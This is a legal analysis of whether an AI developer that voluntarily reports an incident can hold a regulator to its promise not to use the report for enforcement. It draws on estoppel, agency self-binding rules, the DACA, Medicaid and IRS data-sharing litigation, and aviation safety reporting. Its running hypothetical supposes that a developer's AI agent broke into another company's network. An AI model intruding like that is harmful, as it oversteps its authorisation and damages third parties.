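Defendants have done better under the constitutional guarantee of due process. In the early 1950s, the Ohio legislature's "Un-American Activities Commission" questioned four witnesses about communist and other subversive activities. They refused to answer most of its questions, citing their privilege against self-incrimination. The chairman told three of them that the privilege was available and helped the fourth, Brown, word his claim to it. But nobody on the commission mentioned that an Ohio statute had removed the privilege by giving witnesses immunity from state prosecution. Ohio then prosecuted all four for refusing to answer, and its supreme court upheld the convictions, reasoning that people are presumed to know the law.

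In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed three of the convictions. The Court wrote that upholding them would approve "an indefensible sort of entrapment by the State". Nobody had expressly told Brown that he could stay silent, but he won because the commission had acted throughout as if he could. The justices split evenly over the fourth witness, whom the chairman had directed to give his home address, so his conviction stood.

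The Court extended the principle to a company in *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp* (1973). The company had discharged industrial waste into the Monongahela River without a permit in August 1970. An 1899 statute prohibited discharging "any refuse matter" into navigable rivers, but the Army Corps of Engineers, which administered it, had long treated it as covering only waste that obstructed shipping. The trial judge refused to let the company prove that the Corps had misled it. A jury convicted the company on four counts, and the judge imposed the maximum fine of $2,500 on each. The Supreme Court agreed with the prosecutors that the statute also covered waste that did not obstruct shipping, but it sent the case back because the company might still have a defence if it could show that the Corps's mistaken reading had misled it.

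Lower courts call this defence "entrapment by estoppel". In the Tenth Circuit's version, which Price quotes, a defendant must prove that

- a government agent actively misled the defendant about the law;
- the agent was responsible for interpreting, administering or enforcing the law that defines the offence;
- the defendant actually relied on what the agent said, and the reliance was reasonable given who the agent was, which point of law was at issue and what the agent said about it.

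The Ninth Circuit asks whether someone sincerely trying to obey the law would have accepted the information as true and seen no need to inquire further. Courts have rejected the defence where officials sent mixed messages and where state officials gave advice about federal law. They have also rejected it for a licensed firearms dealer, who had his own duty to know the rules.

All these cases concern statements about what the law allows. Courts treat statements about what the government plans to enforce very differently. Starting in 2009, the Justice Department issued memos telling federal prosecutors, with various qualifications, not to prioritize prosecuting people who complied with state marijuana laws. Selling marijuana remained a federal crime, and prosecutors charged some sellers anyway. The sellers argued that they had relied on the memos, but courts repeatedly rejected this argument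 because nobody in the federal government had said that selling marijuana was legal.

A federal judge in Montana acknowledged that this was harsh. The judge wrote that officials' words had been "nebulous, equivocal, and highly qualified", but had still convinced people they could open a business without fear of prosecution. Some of those people now faced mandatory sentences of at least five years. The judge still held that the memos gave them no defence, though the court let them tell the jury about more specific statements they said a particular official had made.

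It is unclear whether the due process defence applies to civil penalties, which the agency in the example would seek. Price found that lower courts seemed to have used it only in criminal prosecutions. He thinks it should cover any punishment, and points to a footnote in *Community Health Services* that groups the river pollution case with rulings on administrative penalties. A related rule, that the government must give fair notice of what it prohibits, does apply outside criminal law. In 2012 the Supreme Court used it to set aside the Federal Communications Commission's action against broadcasters who could not have known that the commission would consider their programmes indecent. But that rule helps people who could not tell what the law required, and a developer could hardly claim not to have known that the law prohibited breaking into another company's network.

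A more basic difficulty is that the agency's assurance led the developer to disclose its violation, not to commit it. The Ohio witnesses stayed silent, and the chemical company discharged its waste, after officials had led them to think their conduct was lawful. But the developer's agent broke into the network before anyone at the company had read the agency's form. The developer therefore needs a rule that protects disclosure.

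### Promises exchanged for information

The most helpful precedents come from criminal investigations, where officials often make promises to get people to talk. In 1971, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must keep a promise that helped induce a guilty plea, and courts have applied similar reasoning to cooperation and immunity agreements.

In *United States v. Rodman* (1975), staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) promised a man under investigation that if he cooperated, they would strongly recommend that prosecutors not charge him. Relying on that promise, he cooperated and incriminated himself. The SEC broke the promise, and prosecutors indicted him. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, upheld the dismissal of the indictment. The staff had promised only a recommendation, which they could make. They had not promised immunity, which the SEC could not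 grant because it does not bring criminal cases.

The Stolt-Nielsen litigation shows how hard it can be for a company to enforce even a signed agreement. Stolt-Nielsen, a shipping group, told the Justice Department's Antitrust Division about a cartel among operators of liquid-chemical tankers. In January 2003 the division agreed in writing not to prosecute the company if, among other conditions, it cooperated fully and had acted promptly to end its part in the cartel after discovering it. The company's evidence helped the division convict two competitors. The division then concluded that Stolt-Nielsen had continued to collude after its lawyer uncovered the cartel, and in 2004 it revoked the agreement.

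A trial judge ordered the division not to indict. In 2006 the Third Circuit lifted that order, holding that the company could use the agreement as a defence after an indictment but not to prevent one. The division indicted the company a few months later. In 2007 another trial judge heard the evidence and dismissed the indictment because the government had not proved that the company had broken the agreement.

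The outcome depended on the written agreement, which set conditions for both sides and left the government to prove that the company had not met its own. Even so, Stolt-Nielsen spent more than three years under threat of prosecution and over a year under indictment. By contrast, an agency that reserves the right to change its policy at any time can do so without showing that the reporter did anything wrong.

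*Commonwealth v. Cosby* (2021), from the Pennsylvania Supreme Court, involved a much less formal promise. In 2005 Bruce Castor, a county district attorney, decided that he could not win a case against the entertainer Bill Cosby for sexually assaulting Andrea Constand, and announced in a press release that he would not bring charges. He later testified that he had meant the decision to be permanent, so that Cosby could no longer plead the Fifth Amendment if Constand sued him. She did sue, and Cosby testified in four depositions, admitting that he had obtained sedatives to give to women he wanted to have sex with. In 2015 a new district attorney charged him, and later used that testimony at trial. A jury convicted him in 2018.

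The Pennsylvania Supreme Court threw out Cosby's conviction and barred another trial. The majority reasoned that Castor had made an unconditional promise, that Cosby had given up his constitutional right to stay silent because of it, and that fairness required the state to keep it. Two other justices agreed that the state had treated Cosby unfairly but would have excluded the tainted evidence and allowed a new trial. Justice Saylor dissented, reading the press release as an ordinary announcement of what one prosecutor had decided for the time being, which bound neither Castor nor his successors. In the release, Castor warned that he would reconsider "this decision" if the need arose. He testified that he meant his decision not to discuss the case in public, and the majority did not think the sentence undid the promise.

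Of these three cases, *Cosby* looks most like the example, because Cosby relied on a public statement that he had not signed and that came with a warning. But a federal court need not follow a Pennsylvania decision, and the majority's reasoning depended on the loss of a Fifth Amendment right, which a company does not have. The Third Circuit stated the general rule similarly in *Stolt-Nielsen*, in a passage that Price quotes: the government must keep its agreements strictly "to the extent the agreements require defendants to sacrifice constitutional rights". Stolt-Nielsen won even though it was a company, but it had a contract.

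### Would the developer win?

The developer can probably show that the agency had authority to publish the assurance, if senior officials approved the form. Agencies have wide freedom to set enforcement priorities and may tell the public what those are. An agency's authority to bind itself not to enforce a statute in future is much less clear, unless Congress has granted it. The promises in Stolt-Nielsen rested on prosecutors' well-established power to make agreements with individual suspects.

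Courts can also be strict about an official's rank, even when outsiders cannot check it. In a Third Circuit case that Price describes, an informant said two officials had permitted him to hold a large quantity of cocaine. He lost because the officials could not give that permission without approval from more senior officers.

The wording of the assurance is a bigger problem. Estoppel traditionally requires a false statement of fact, and the agency said only that it "does not intend" to use reports for enforcement. If that was its intention when it wrote the form, the statement was true, even if the agency later changed its mind. The developer cannot treat the assurance as a statement about the law either, because the agency never said that the break-in was lawful or that reporting it would make it lawful.

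The developer would have a much stronger argument if officials had planned from the start to use the reports in enforcement cases, because the assurance would have been false when the agency published it. The clause about changing the policy would not help the agency, since the agency would not have changed its policy. Knowingly publishing a false assurance would also come as close to affirmative misconduct as a developer is likely to find. To prove that officials had this plan, the developer would need the agency's internal emails or a witness from inside the agency.

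If the agency was sincere, the main dispute would be whether anyone could reasonably rely on a policy that the agency "may change at any time". The marijuana cases suggest that courts take such reservations at face value. One judge rejected a defence because the Justice Department's memos did not "create enforceable rights". Price doubts that ordinary people read disclaimers that way. They may see disclaimers as lawyers' technicalities, like the harsh terms in a consumer contract, and they expect the government to keep its word because it normally does.

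A company that employs lawyers to read the form will find it hard to say the same. Its better argument is that the clause doesn't mention reports the agency already holds. By filing on Monday, the developer accepted that the agency might withdraw the offer on Friday, but not necessarily that it could then use Monday's report. The agency would answer that its policy covers the use of reports, so a change applies to any later use. Both readings are plausible, which weakens the developer's case because a careful company would have noticed the ambiguity and asked about it. If the agency had replied in writing that changes would apply only to later reports, the developer's reliance would be far easier to defend.

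The developer also has to show that it relied on the assurance. An internal memo recommending disclosure because of the agency's policy would be good evidence. If the developer was going to publish an account of the incident anyway, as Anthropic did, the agency could argue that the assurance made no difference.

The developer has a stronger argument about harm than most people who have tried to estop the government. The health care provider in *Community Health Services* had only been led to do something that "could be corrected at a later time", but a developer cannot take back a disclosure. The Court also asked whether the provider was worse off than if it had never received the money. The equivalent question here is whether the developer is worse off than if it had never filed a report. Without the report, it might never have faced a case, because the victim had not noticed the intrusion.

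The agency would reply that escaping detection is not a legal right. That reply is strong if the developer had a duty to report, but weaker if reporting was voluntary, because the developer gave up its freedom to keep quiet. The harm to the developer is also smaller if the victim later discovers the break-in on its own and complains.

The developer would probably lose on estoppel and under the due process cases as courts have applied them so far. Its chances would improve considerably if it could prove that the agency had lied, or produce a written promise from a senior official about this particular report.

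### Should courts protect disclosures anyway?

Price accepts the general rule that people who break the law because officials promised not to enforce it do so at their own risk. But he would make an exception for information people give the government. His main example is Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), a program that began in 2012 and let people who had entered the United States unlawfully as children apply for a temporary, renewable promise that the government would not deport them. Applicants had to give their names and addresses and, in effect, document their own immigration violations. The Department of Homeland Security said on its website that it would generally not pass this information to enforcement officers for deportation cases. It added that it could change this policy "at any time without notice" and that the policy gave applicants no legal rights. This disclaimer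 was even broader than the one in the example, but Price still thinks due process should protect the applicants.

His argument starts from the separation of powers, the usual reason for refusing to enforce such promises. A court that stops the government from enforcing a law because officials promised not to lets those officials cancel what Congress enacted. But if the court bars only the use of information that people supplied in reliance on an assurance, the law stays in force and the government can still investigate in the ordinary way. That leaves the government no worse off than if it had never promised leniency, whereas using the information would leave it better off, because the people it wanted to pursue would have done the investigating for it.

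Price adds that enforcement is unusually unfair when the government singles people out because it had told them they could avoid enforcement by coming forward. He answers the objection that *Raley* and the pollution case concerned statements about legality by arguing that the relevant conduct here is handing over information, which the government had treated as lawful and invited people to do. He would therefore bar the government from deporting an applicant unless it could show that it had learned of the person's presence in some other way. This resembles the burden of proof that *Kastigar* places on prosecutors. He would apply the same approach whenever the government invites damaging disclosures with explicit assurances about how it will use them, and gives the example of companies that report their own antitrust violations.

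Courts have not adopted a general rule that the government must keep such promises. A federal judge in Maryland used estoppel to order the government to honour its DACA information policy, but an appeals court reversed the order in 2019.

The best case against Price begins with the disclaimer, in which the department plainly told applicants that it might change the policy without notice and that they were acquiring no rights. A court that protects them anyway gives them a guarantee that the department expressly refused. Judge King of the Fifth Circuit took a similar view of the government's freedom in a 2015 dissent, though she was defending a related immigration program. She counted it in the program's favour that applications would help the department find people if it later decided to deport them, and called this "good policing". Courts also allow the police to deceive suspects in many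 situations. Price answers that police use deception to uncover crimes, whereas the government had told applicants that this program was for their own benefit.

Agencies might also stop offering assurances in response to Price's rule. If a cautious statement of policy can bind an agency permanently, its lawyers will advise it to say nothing, and those who submit reports will know less about how the agency plans to treat them. The Supreme Court raised the same worry about official advice in *Richmond*.

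Price's argument also fits an AI developer less well than a DACA applicant. He wants courts to be far more sympathetic to ordinary citizens than to sophisticated businesses, and a large developer can pay lawyers to explain what "at any time" means. His claim that the restriction burdens the government little assumes that the government has other ways of finding the violation. It could learn from many sources that a person was living in the country unlawfully, but in the example only the developer knows about the break-in. If the agency may not use the report, even as a lead, it may never be able to bring a case, and the restriction then works much like immunity from punishment. Price could fairly reply that without the assurance the agency would have had neither a case nor a report. But that reply concerns whether the bargain is a good one, and on his own account of the separation of powers,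 Congress should normally decide which violations go unpunished.

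## When an agency must follow or explain a change in its data policy

A developer that pleads estoppel asks a court to make the agency keep its promise. The developer can also ask for less, on two grounds that courts accept more readily. If the agency used the developer's report while its policy was still in force, the developer can argue that the agency broke its own rule. If the agency withdrew the policy first, the developer can argue that it did so without giving proper reasons.

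### Following its own rules

In 1953 the government was trying to deport Joseph Accardi, an Italian who had entered the United States unlawfully two decades earlier. Regulations let the Board of Immigration Appeals use its own judgment in deciding whether to suspend his deportation. Accardi alleged that before the board ruled, the Attorney General had circulated a list of "unsavory characters" he wanted to deport, with Accardi's name on it. In *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), the Supreme Court held that the Attorney General could not dictate the board's decision while those regulations stood. He could amend them, but until he did he had to follow them. Accardi won a hearing on his allegation but failed to prove it, and the Court ruled against him the following year.

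The rule matters to reporters because it lets an agency make promises that people can believe. Magill (2009) points out in *Agency Self-Regulation* that a government can easily announce today that it will respect someone's interests and ignore the announcement next year. The announcement becomes credible when somebody outside the agency can enforce it, and under *Accardi* a court can. A change of administration does not by itself free an agency from its existing rules.

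Courts reliably enforce only some kinds of rule. The safest is a legislative rule, which is a regulation the agency adopted after publishing a proposal and inviting comments. Agencies also announce limits on themselves in memos, manuals, press releases and policy statements, and the federal appeals court in Washington asks whether the agency meant such a document to be "binding". Magill finds the results hard to predict. The most encouraging case for someone reporting an incident is *United States v. Heffner* (1969). The tax authorities had announced in a press release that their criminal investigators would warn taxpayers of their rights at a first meeting. An investigator did not give Heffner the full warning, and the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out his conviction because the jury had heard what he told the investigator.

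Agencies have a reason to avoid sounding as firm as that press release. The FDA once told corn producers that it would not prosecute over shipments with no more than 20 parts per billion of contaminants such as aflatoxin, a poison that mould produces. In 1987 the appeals court in Washington held the figure invalid because the FDA had bound itself to it without first inviting public comment. An agency that wants to reassure people who report incidents without spending months on rulemaking is therefore safer if it words its assurance loosely. The clause "may change this policy at any time" on the form in the example helps the agency by warning them and by supporting an argument that the assurance was never a rule.

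The developer would be in a considerably stronger position if the agency put the same promise in a regulation. A regulation can give judges a standard to apply, and so overcome the *Chaney* presumption against reviewing enforcement decisions. Magill gives the example of a group that the Interior Department refused to recognise as an Indian tribe. Judge Posner wrote that courts would normally not decide such a question, but that the department had opened its decision to review by issuing regulations with criteria of a kind courts routinely apply. The appeals court in Washington seems to have partly retreated from this approach in some later decisions.

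The agency can still repeal a regulation, but it has to spend time and money on a new rulemaking and then defend its reasons in court. The delay helps a developer, which would see the proposed repeal and could stop volunteering reports before it took effect. The developer could also argue that the repeal should not apply to reports it had already filed, because the Supreme Court held in 1988 that an agency may not make retroactive rules unless Congress has clearly authorised them. The agency would answer that using an old report under a new rule is not retroactive, since the use comes after the change.

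### When a breach has consequences

In *American Farm Lines v. Black Ball Freight Service* (1970), the Supreme Court held that an agency may relax a procedural rule it adopted for the orderly conduct of its business, unless the person complaining can show substantial prejudice. The Interstate Commerce Commission had given a trucking company temporary permission to carry military freight, although the company's application lacked details that the commission's rules required. Competing carriers objected, but the commission had written those rules to get useful information, not mainly to protect competitors.

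The distinction is easy to apply to AI reports in extreme cases. A rule that the intake office must log each report within two days serves the agency's convenience, and a developer would gain nothing by proving that the office took four. A rule that bars enforcement lawyers from reading the reports protects the reporter, who could be penalized if the agency broke it.

*United States v. Caceres* (1979) is more troubling for reporters because it concerned evidence. Alfredo Caceres offered a tax agent a bribe during an audit, and the agent wore a hidden transmitter at their later meetings. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) manual required Justice Department approval for such recordings, which the agents had not properly obtained for two of the meetings. The Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use the recordings anyway. Neither the Constitution nor any statute required the approval, and the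 Court feared that agencies would stop writing protective rules if every breach cost them evidence. Justice Marshall dissented, arguing that due process requires the government to follow rules it has made to protect people.

Although Caceres lost, the majority's reasoning could still help a developer that reports to an agency. The majority observed that Caceres could not claim to have relied on the rule about approvals, since he did not know that anyone was recording him. It suggested that due process might apply if someone had reasonably relied on a regulation meant for his guidance or benefit and had suffered substantially when the agency broke it. That describes a developer that reports because a regulation bars the agency from using the report, but it fits the developer in the example less well because the form is not a regulation.

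*Caceres* also distinguished asking a criminal court to exclude evidence, as Caceres did, from asking a court to set aside an agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act. That 1946 statute governs how federal agencies act and lets judges set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". An agency's breach of its own rules may well be a reason to do so. If the agency fined the developer based on a report that its own regulation had put off limits, a court might well cancel the fine. If the agency gave the report to federal prosecutors in breach of the same regulation, the developer would have to ask the criminal court to exclude it, and the decision against Caceres would be a precedent against the developer.

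### Giving reasons for a change

More often an agency will change its policy before it acts. The leading case on what it must then do is *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). For years the Federal Communications Commission had tolerated isolated swear words on live television. After Cher and Nicole Richie swore during award shows on Fox, it decided that even a single expletive could be indecent. The Supreme Court upheld the new policy by five votes to four. An agency that changes course must show that it knows it is doing so and give good reasons for the new policy, but it need not convince a judge that the new policy is better than the old. It owes a more detailed explanation if the new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or if people have come to rely seriously on the old one. (The 2012 ruling for the broadcasters came in a later round of the same dispute.)

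In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016), the Supreme Court found that the Labor Department had not adequately explained a change in policy. From 1978 the department had accepted that car dealers did not owe overtime pay to service advisers, the employees who sell repairs to customers. In 2011 it reversed itself with almost no explanation, although dealers had built their pay arrangements around the old position. The Court held that the department had to explain more because the industry had relied on the policy for decades, and that judges should not defer to the department's new reading of the law. Two years later the Court interpreted the statute itself and ruled for the dealers.

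The closest precedent for an AI assurance is *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), about the first Trump administration's attempt to end DACA. Both sides agreed that the department could end the program, but the Supreme Court held, five to four, that it had not done so properly. The department had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while ending the benefits that came with it, such as permission to work. It also had not considered how far people had relied on the program by enrolling in degree courses, starting businesses or having children.

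The government argued that nobody could rely on DACA, because the memo that created it conferred no rights and granted protection for only two years at a time. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that such disclaimers affect how much weight reliance deserves. But they do not automatically eliminate that weight, and the department had to do the weighing itself. This reasoning helps a developer more than estoppel does. A judge may reject an estoppel claim simply because the policy said "may change this policy at any time", but a judge following *Regents* would still ask whether the agency had considered the companies that filed reports under the old policy, and whether it had considered a more limited change, such as keeping the old promise for the reports it already held.

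The Court also refused to consider reasons that a later secretary added after the lawsuits began. An agency cannot wait until a developer sues and then have its lawyers write the explanation.

Scholars disagree about how much *Regents* changed. Vester argues in *Turning Square Corners* that before *Regents* the Supreme Court had mainly protected businesses that faced regulation and had invested in reliance on existing rules, and that the decision extended this protection to people who benefit indirectly from a policy, such as the families and employers of DACA recipients. Lower courts have since used the decision often, including against the Biden administration when it reversed immigration policies from Trump's first term. Critics think these courts have made it too hard for an elected government to change policy. Price, who would protect the information that DACA applicants supplied, was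 one of these critics and thought the opinion looked as if the Chief Justice had written it for a single case. An AI developer doesn't need the contested extension, because it is a business that faces regulation, and courts already protected such businesses before *Regents*.

*FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025) shows the risk of relying on vague promises. Companies applied to the FDA for permission to sell flavoured e-cigarette liquids, following its published guidance on what evidence to submit. The FDA refused. The companies complained that it had changed its requirements after they applied, and the Fifth Circuit agreed. The Supreme Court unanimously set that decision aside. It read the guidance as largely noncommittal about what studies the companies would need, and found the refusals consistent enough with it. The FDA had also failed to look at marketing plans that it had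 earlier called critical, and the Court sent the case back for the Fifth Circuit to reconsider whether that failure had made any difference.

A developer therefore has to identify a position that the agency held and then abandoned. The form in the example is clear enough about attaching a report to a complaint, but not about using a report as a lead to other evidence. An agency that built its case from the victim's logs could argue that it had not changed any policy and so did not owe anyone an explanation.

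### Decisions that a court will review

An agency has to defend its reasons only if someone can challenge its decision in court. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts can usually review only a "final" action. To be final, an action must complete the agency's decision-making, and it must fix someone's rights or obligations or have legal consequences.

A published notice that the agency will use reports for enforcement would satisfy the first condition. The second is open to argument. The agency could argue that the notice deprives nobody of anything, because the old assurance created no rights and the developer will lose something only if a penalty follows. It might add that *Chaney* shields decisions about when to enforce from review. The government lost a similar argument in *Regents*, but partly because DACA went beyond non-enforcement and gave people work permits and other benefits,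 which an assurance on a reporting form does not. The developer's best reply is that *Chaney* protects an agency's decision not to enforce, while this agency has announced that it will use reports for enforcement.

An agency's unannounced decision to use one developer's report is even harder to challenge early. In *FTC v. Standard Oil Company of California* (1980), the Supreme Court held that an oil company had to wait for the outcome of the Federal Trade Commission's case against it before going to court, even though defending the case would be expensive and disruptive. The developer would likewise have to go through the agency's proceeding and raise the unexplained change of policy when it appealed the penalty.

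Even a developer that wins usually gets a better explanation rather than a lasting ban. The court sets the decision aside or sends it back, and the agency may then make the same decision again with better reasons. The agency can do this because a ruling that it reasoned badly leaves open whether good reasons exist, and Congress gave it the choice of policy. Judges who reject estoppel are comfortable with this kind of claim because it does not let one administration give away the enforcement powers of the next. In the meantime, the old policy may come back into force. A federal judge in California recently undid several 2025 policies on immigration arrests at courthouses because the agencies had not given sound reasons, according to JURIST's *US federal judge reverses federal policies on courthouse immigration arrests*.

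### What DACA applicants told the government

In three sets of cases, people gave the government information under one policy, and the government later wanted to use it under another. All three arose from immigration enforcement, and the information in each was mostly about where to find people.

DACA applicants had the weakest promise, because the Department of Homeland Security had reserved the right to change its data policy without notice. When the administration announced the end of DACA in September 2017, the department reworded its website. Under the new wording, the department would generally not "proactively" provide applicants' information to immigration enforcement officers, which left open whether it would do so if the officers asked.

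Applicants and their supporters sued in several courts. The Maryland judge who used estoppel to enforce the data policy had upheld the decision to end DACA. In *Casa de Maryland v. DHS* (2019), the Fourth Circuit reversed both rulings. It held that the department had not adequately explained why it was ending DACA, but it also lifted the order requiring the department to follow its data policy.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, had been more receptive a few months earlier, in the case that later reached the Supreme Court as *Regents*. The applicants argued that using their information against them would violate due process, and the court denied the government's motion to dismiss that claim. It found that they had plausibly alleged that the department had changed its policy and that the change was unfair enough to violate the Constitution. Because courts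 assume at this early stage that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, the ruling established only that such a claim can survive a motion to dismiss. The Supreme Court's 2020 decision did not resolve the claim.

Of the three, this is the closest parallel to the form in the example, because people volunteered damaging information despite an express warning that the policy might change. A developer could cite the Ninth Circuit to argue that such a warning does not defeat the claim at the outset. But the applicants were individuals who risked deportation from the country where they had grown up, and the court was applying a test of whether the government's conduct shocks the conscience. A judge is unlikely to find that a civil penalty against a technology company with its own legal department meets that test.

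### Medicaid patients' records

Litigation over Medicaid provides the fullest record of what a court can do for people whose data the government has already collected. Medicaid is the health insurance program for people on low incomes that the states run with federal money. Since 2013 or earlier, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had a policy of not using information from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) to enforce immigration law. In a 2013 memo entitled a "clarification of existing practices", ICE described what it did without promising to continue. But the government publicised the policy to patients, and according to the Economic Policy Institute's *HHS shares personal information on Medicaid recipients with immigration enforcement agency*, people who enrolled were explicitly told that immigration officers would not use what they disclosed. CMS also had a policy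 of using personal information only to run its health programs.

In June 2025 CMS began sending patient data to ICE without announcing it. A formal agreement in July gave ICE access to databases covering more than 78 million people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. Twenty states sued, claiming that the agencies had acted arbitrarily, broken privacy statutes and in effect attached a new condition to federal Medicaid money.

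In August 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California barred ICE from using the 20 states' Medicaid data for immigration enforcement, including data it already had (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2025). He saw nothing inherently unlawful in one agency giving such data to another, and even doubted that CMS could have kept its old policy if ICE's parent department objected. But he found that states, doctors and patients had relied on the old policies, and that the agencies had apparently not considered this, or the likely damage to Medicaid, before their "bolt-from-the-blue reversal". They had also apparently not considered giving ICE only the addresses of people in the country unlawfully, which seemed to be what it mainly wanted. The ban would end 14 days after the agencies completed a proper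 decision.

They took just over three months. On November 21, the government filed the U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice of Completion of Decisionmaking Process by Defendants* (2025), telling the court that it had finished. The states, by then 22 of them, asked for a new injunction. In its memo, ICE now discussed reliance at length and concluded that the reliance of people unlawfully in the country deserved "little to no weight", and that the agency's interest in finding them outweighed any reliance interest they did have.

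Chhabria accepted this at the end of December in a second ruling with the same title, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). He wrote that the agencies' documents were "hardly masterpieces", but that the law gives an agency leeway in weighing reliance against its other aims. He also treated the new policies as final actions, since the agencies had completed their decision and claimed a legal right to the data based on it. The ruling allowed ICE to obtain the citizenship and immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number of people who were not lawfully in the country.

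All other data stayed off limits. The agencies had not made clear whether ICE could also request data about citizens, or even medical records, and had not explained why basic details would not be enough. The government said at a hearing that the policy did not cover citizens, but said in a later brief that the policy did not rule them out. CMS could not send even the basic details if they could not be separated from protected material.

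The order was hard to enforce. Sharing resumed in January 2026, and on January 7 CMS sent ICE a file on millions of people, including some who were in the country lawfully. In March the plaintiff states asked the court to enforce its order. At a hearing on April 30, the government agreed to stop using the 22 states' data until the judge clarified the order's limits (Adlin, 2026, *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight*). In late May the judge paused the sharing.

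ICE was supposed to delete the January file of Medicaid data. According to Michigan Public's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026), it emerged in July that CMS had accidentally sent ICE the same file again. ICE deleted the new copy, searched more widely and found that half a dozen of its users still had the old one. An ICE official told the court that it was technically difficult to promise that the agency had found every version. ICE had also passed the data to Palantir, whose app shows ICE agents the addresses of people they may deport.

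On September 3 Chhabria ruled that ICE may not have the data of people with valid visas (Becker, *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*). He was sceptical about giving it the data of DACA recipients and others who are in the country lawfully but temporarily. Six days later he was still unsure how the injunction should apply to DACA recipients and ordered the two sides to agree on its scope (Lotshaw 2026, *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*). The case has not reached a final judgment.

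### What the Medicaid orders imply for AI reports

Suppose the agency in the example drops its assurance overnight and sends all its AI incident reports to its enforcement staff. The August order suggests that a court could stop it, even for reports it already holds, if developers had relied on the assurance and the agency had not considered that reliance. The December order suggests that the agency could then write a memo finding that the reliance deserved little weight because the form had warned developers, and resume sharing the reports. If events followed the Medicaid timetable, the developers would gain a delay of about five months.

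They might also keep part of their protection longer. Chhabria looked at each kind of data separately and blocked whatever the agencies had not justified. An agency could probably explain why it wanted the date of an intrusion and the name of the victim. It might find it harder to explain why its enforcement lawyers needed every developer's internal reviews and safety test results when they could investigate the intrusion in the ordinary way.

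In two respects, the developer's case is stronger than the states' was. Federal statutes provide that other agencies "shall" make information about immigrants' identity and location available to the Department of Homeland Security, and Chhabria thought that Congress could hardly have been clearer. No general statute requires an agency to give AI incident reports to prosecutors or to its own enforcement staff. ICE could also discount the immigrants' reliance because the law already required most of them to tell the department where they lived. An agency could likewise discount a developer's reliance if the developer had a duty to report the incident, but not if it volunteered the report.

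Other differences favour the agency. The states could show harm to a program that insures tens of millions of people, with patients leaving it and hospitals losing money. A developer would have to show that the agency's change would harm the reporting scheme or the developer itself, and the risk of a fine may not persuade a judge to intervene before the case is over. In New York, a judge refused to block the same health department's plan to share aid recipients' information with other agencies because the nonprofits that sued had not shown irreparable harm, according to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*. The Privacy Act, which limits how federal agencies share personal records, does not protect companies.

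ICE's difficulty with its copies also applies here. Transcripts of an AI agent's actions are as easy to forward as a list of addresses, and a lawyer who has read an account of what went wrong will remember it after deleting the file. A court that enjoins the use of a report may have no good way to tell whether the report prompted an investigation that starts six months later.

### Tax records and what a statute adds

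Tax records had firmer protection from the start. Millions of people who are in the United States unlawfully file tax returns, and the IRS encouraged them to do so by assuring them that the law kept their information confidential. That assurance was based on the tax code, which since the 1970s has made returns confidential and barred officials from disclosing their contents unless the code itself allows it. An official who deliberately breaks this rule commits a crime, and the taxpayer can sue for damages.

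In April 2025 the Treasury, which includes the IRS, agreed to give ICE the addresses of people ICE was investigating. The agreement relied on an exception for criminal investigations unrelated to tax. To use the exception, the requesting agency must identify the taxpayer by name and address, state which criminal law it is enforcing and explain why the information may be relevant. Only officials who are "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation may receive it.

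Immigrant groups sued, and in May 2025 a judge refused to block the arrangement, as WTTW News' *Judge Orders RFK Jr.'s Health Department to Stop Sharing Medicaid Data* (2025) mentions. ICE had only an agreement at that point, and the judge read the exception as covering addresses if ICE wanted them for genuine criminal investigations and met the conditions.

That summer ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS supplied roughly 47,000. In November 2025 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly suspended the sharing in a separate lawsuit in the same Washington court. She found that the IRS had probably broken the statute because it had accepted requests without a proper address for the taxpayer, and because ICE had named a single official as the person engaged in all the investigations. Both rulings were preliminary, and the litigation continued into 2026.

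The statute changed the legal question. Chhabria had to decide whether ICE had adequately considered people's reliance, and he felt bound to defer once ICE had written a few pages on it. Kollar-Kotelly could check ICE's requests against a list of conditions that Congress had written. If a request lacked an address, the IRS could not fix that by explaining its decision better, and neither agency could repeal the conditions. Taxpayers also did not have to show that they had relied on anything.

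But the statute's exceptions limited how far it protected them. The May ruling depended on an exception that Congress wrote decades earlier for ordinary criminal investigations, and ICE might have satisfied it with more careful requests. An AI developer would have the same problem under a statute that kept incident reports confidential except in criminal investigations, since prosecutors could treat the break-in in the example as a crime.

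## Protection written into statutes, regulations and contracts

Taxpayers had firmer protection than Medicaid patients because the IRS could not rewrite the tax code. People who report aviation mistakes and cyberattacks also have legal protections, and Texas and Utah now offer similar ones to AI companies. The government cannot withdraw most of these protections as easily as it can withdraw an assurance, but each has exceptions, and several would apply to the developer in the example.

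### Aviation reports

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly escaped. The crew told the airline, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. According to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA set up its reporting program after the investigation of a 1974 crash revealed how little information people in aviation shared.

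The FAA started its own program on April 30, 1975, inviting pilots to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), an FAA advisory circular, recounts that the agency decided it would get more reports if NASA received them and kept the reporters anonymous. The two agencies signed an agreement that August, and the FAA dates NASA's system to 1976.

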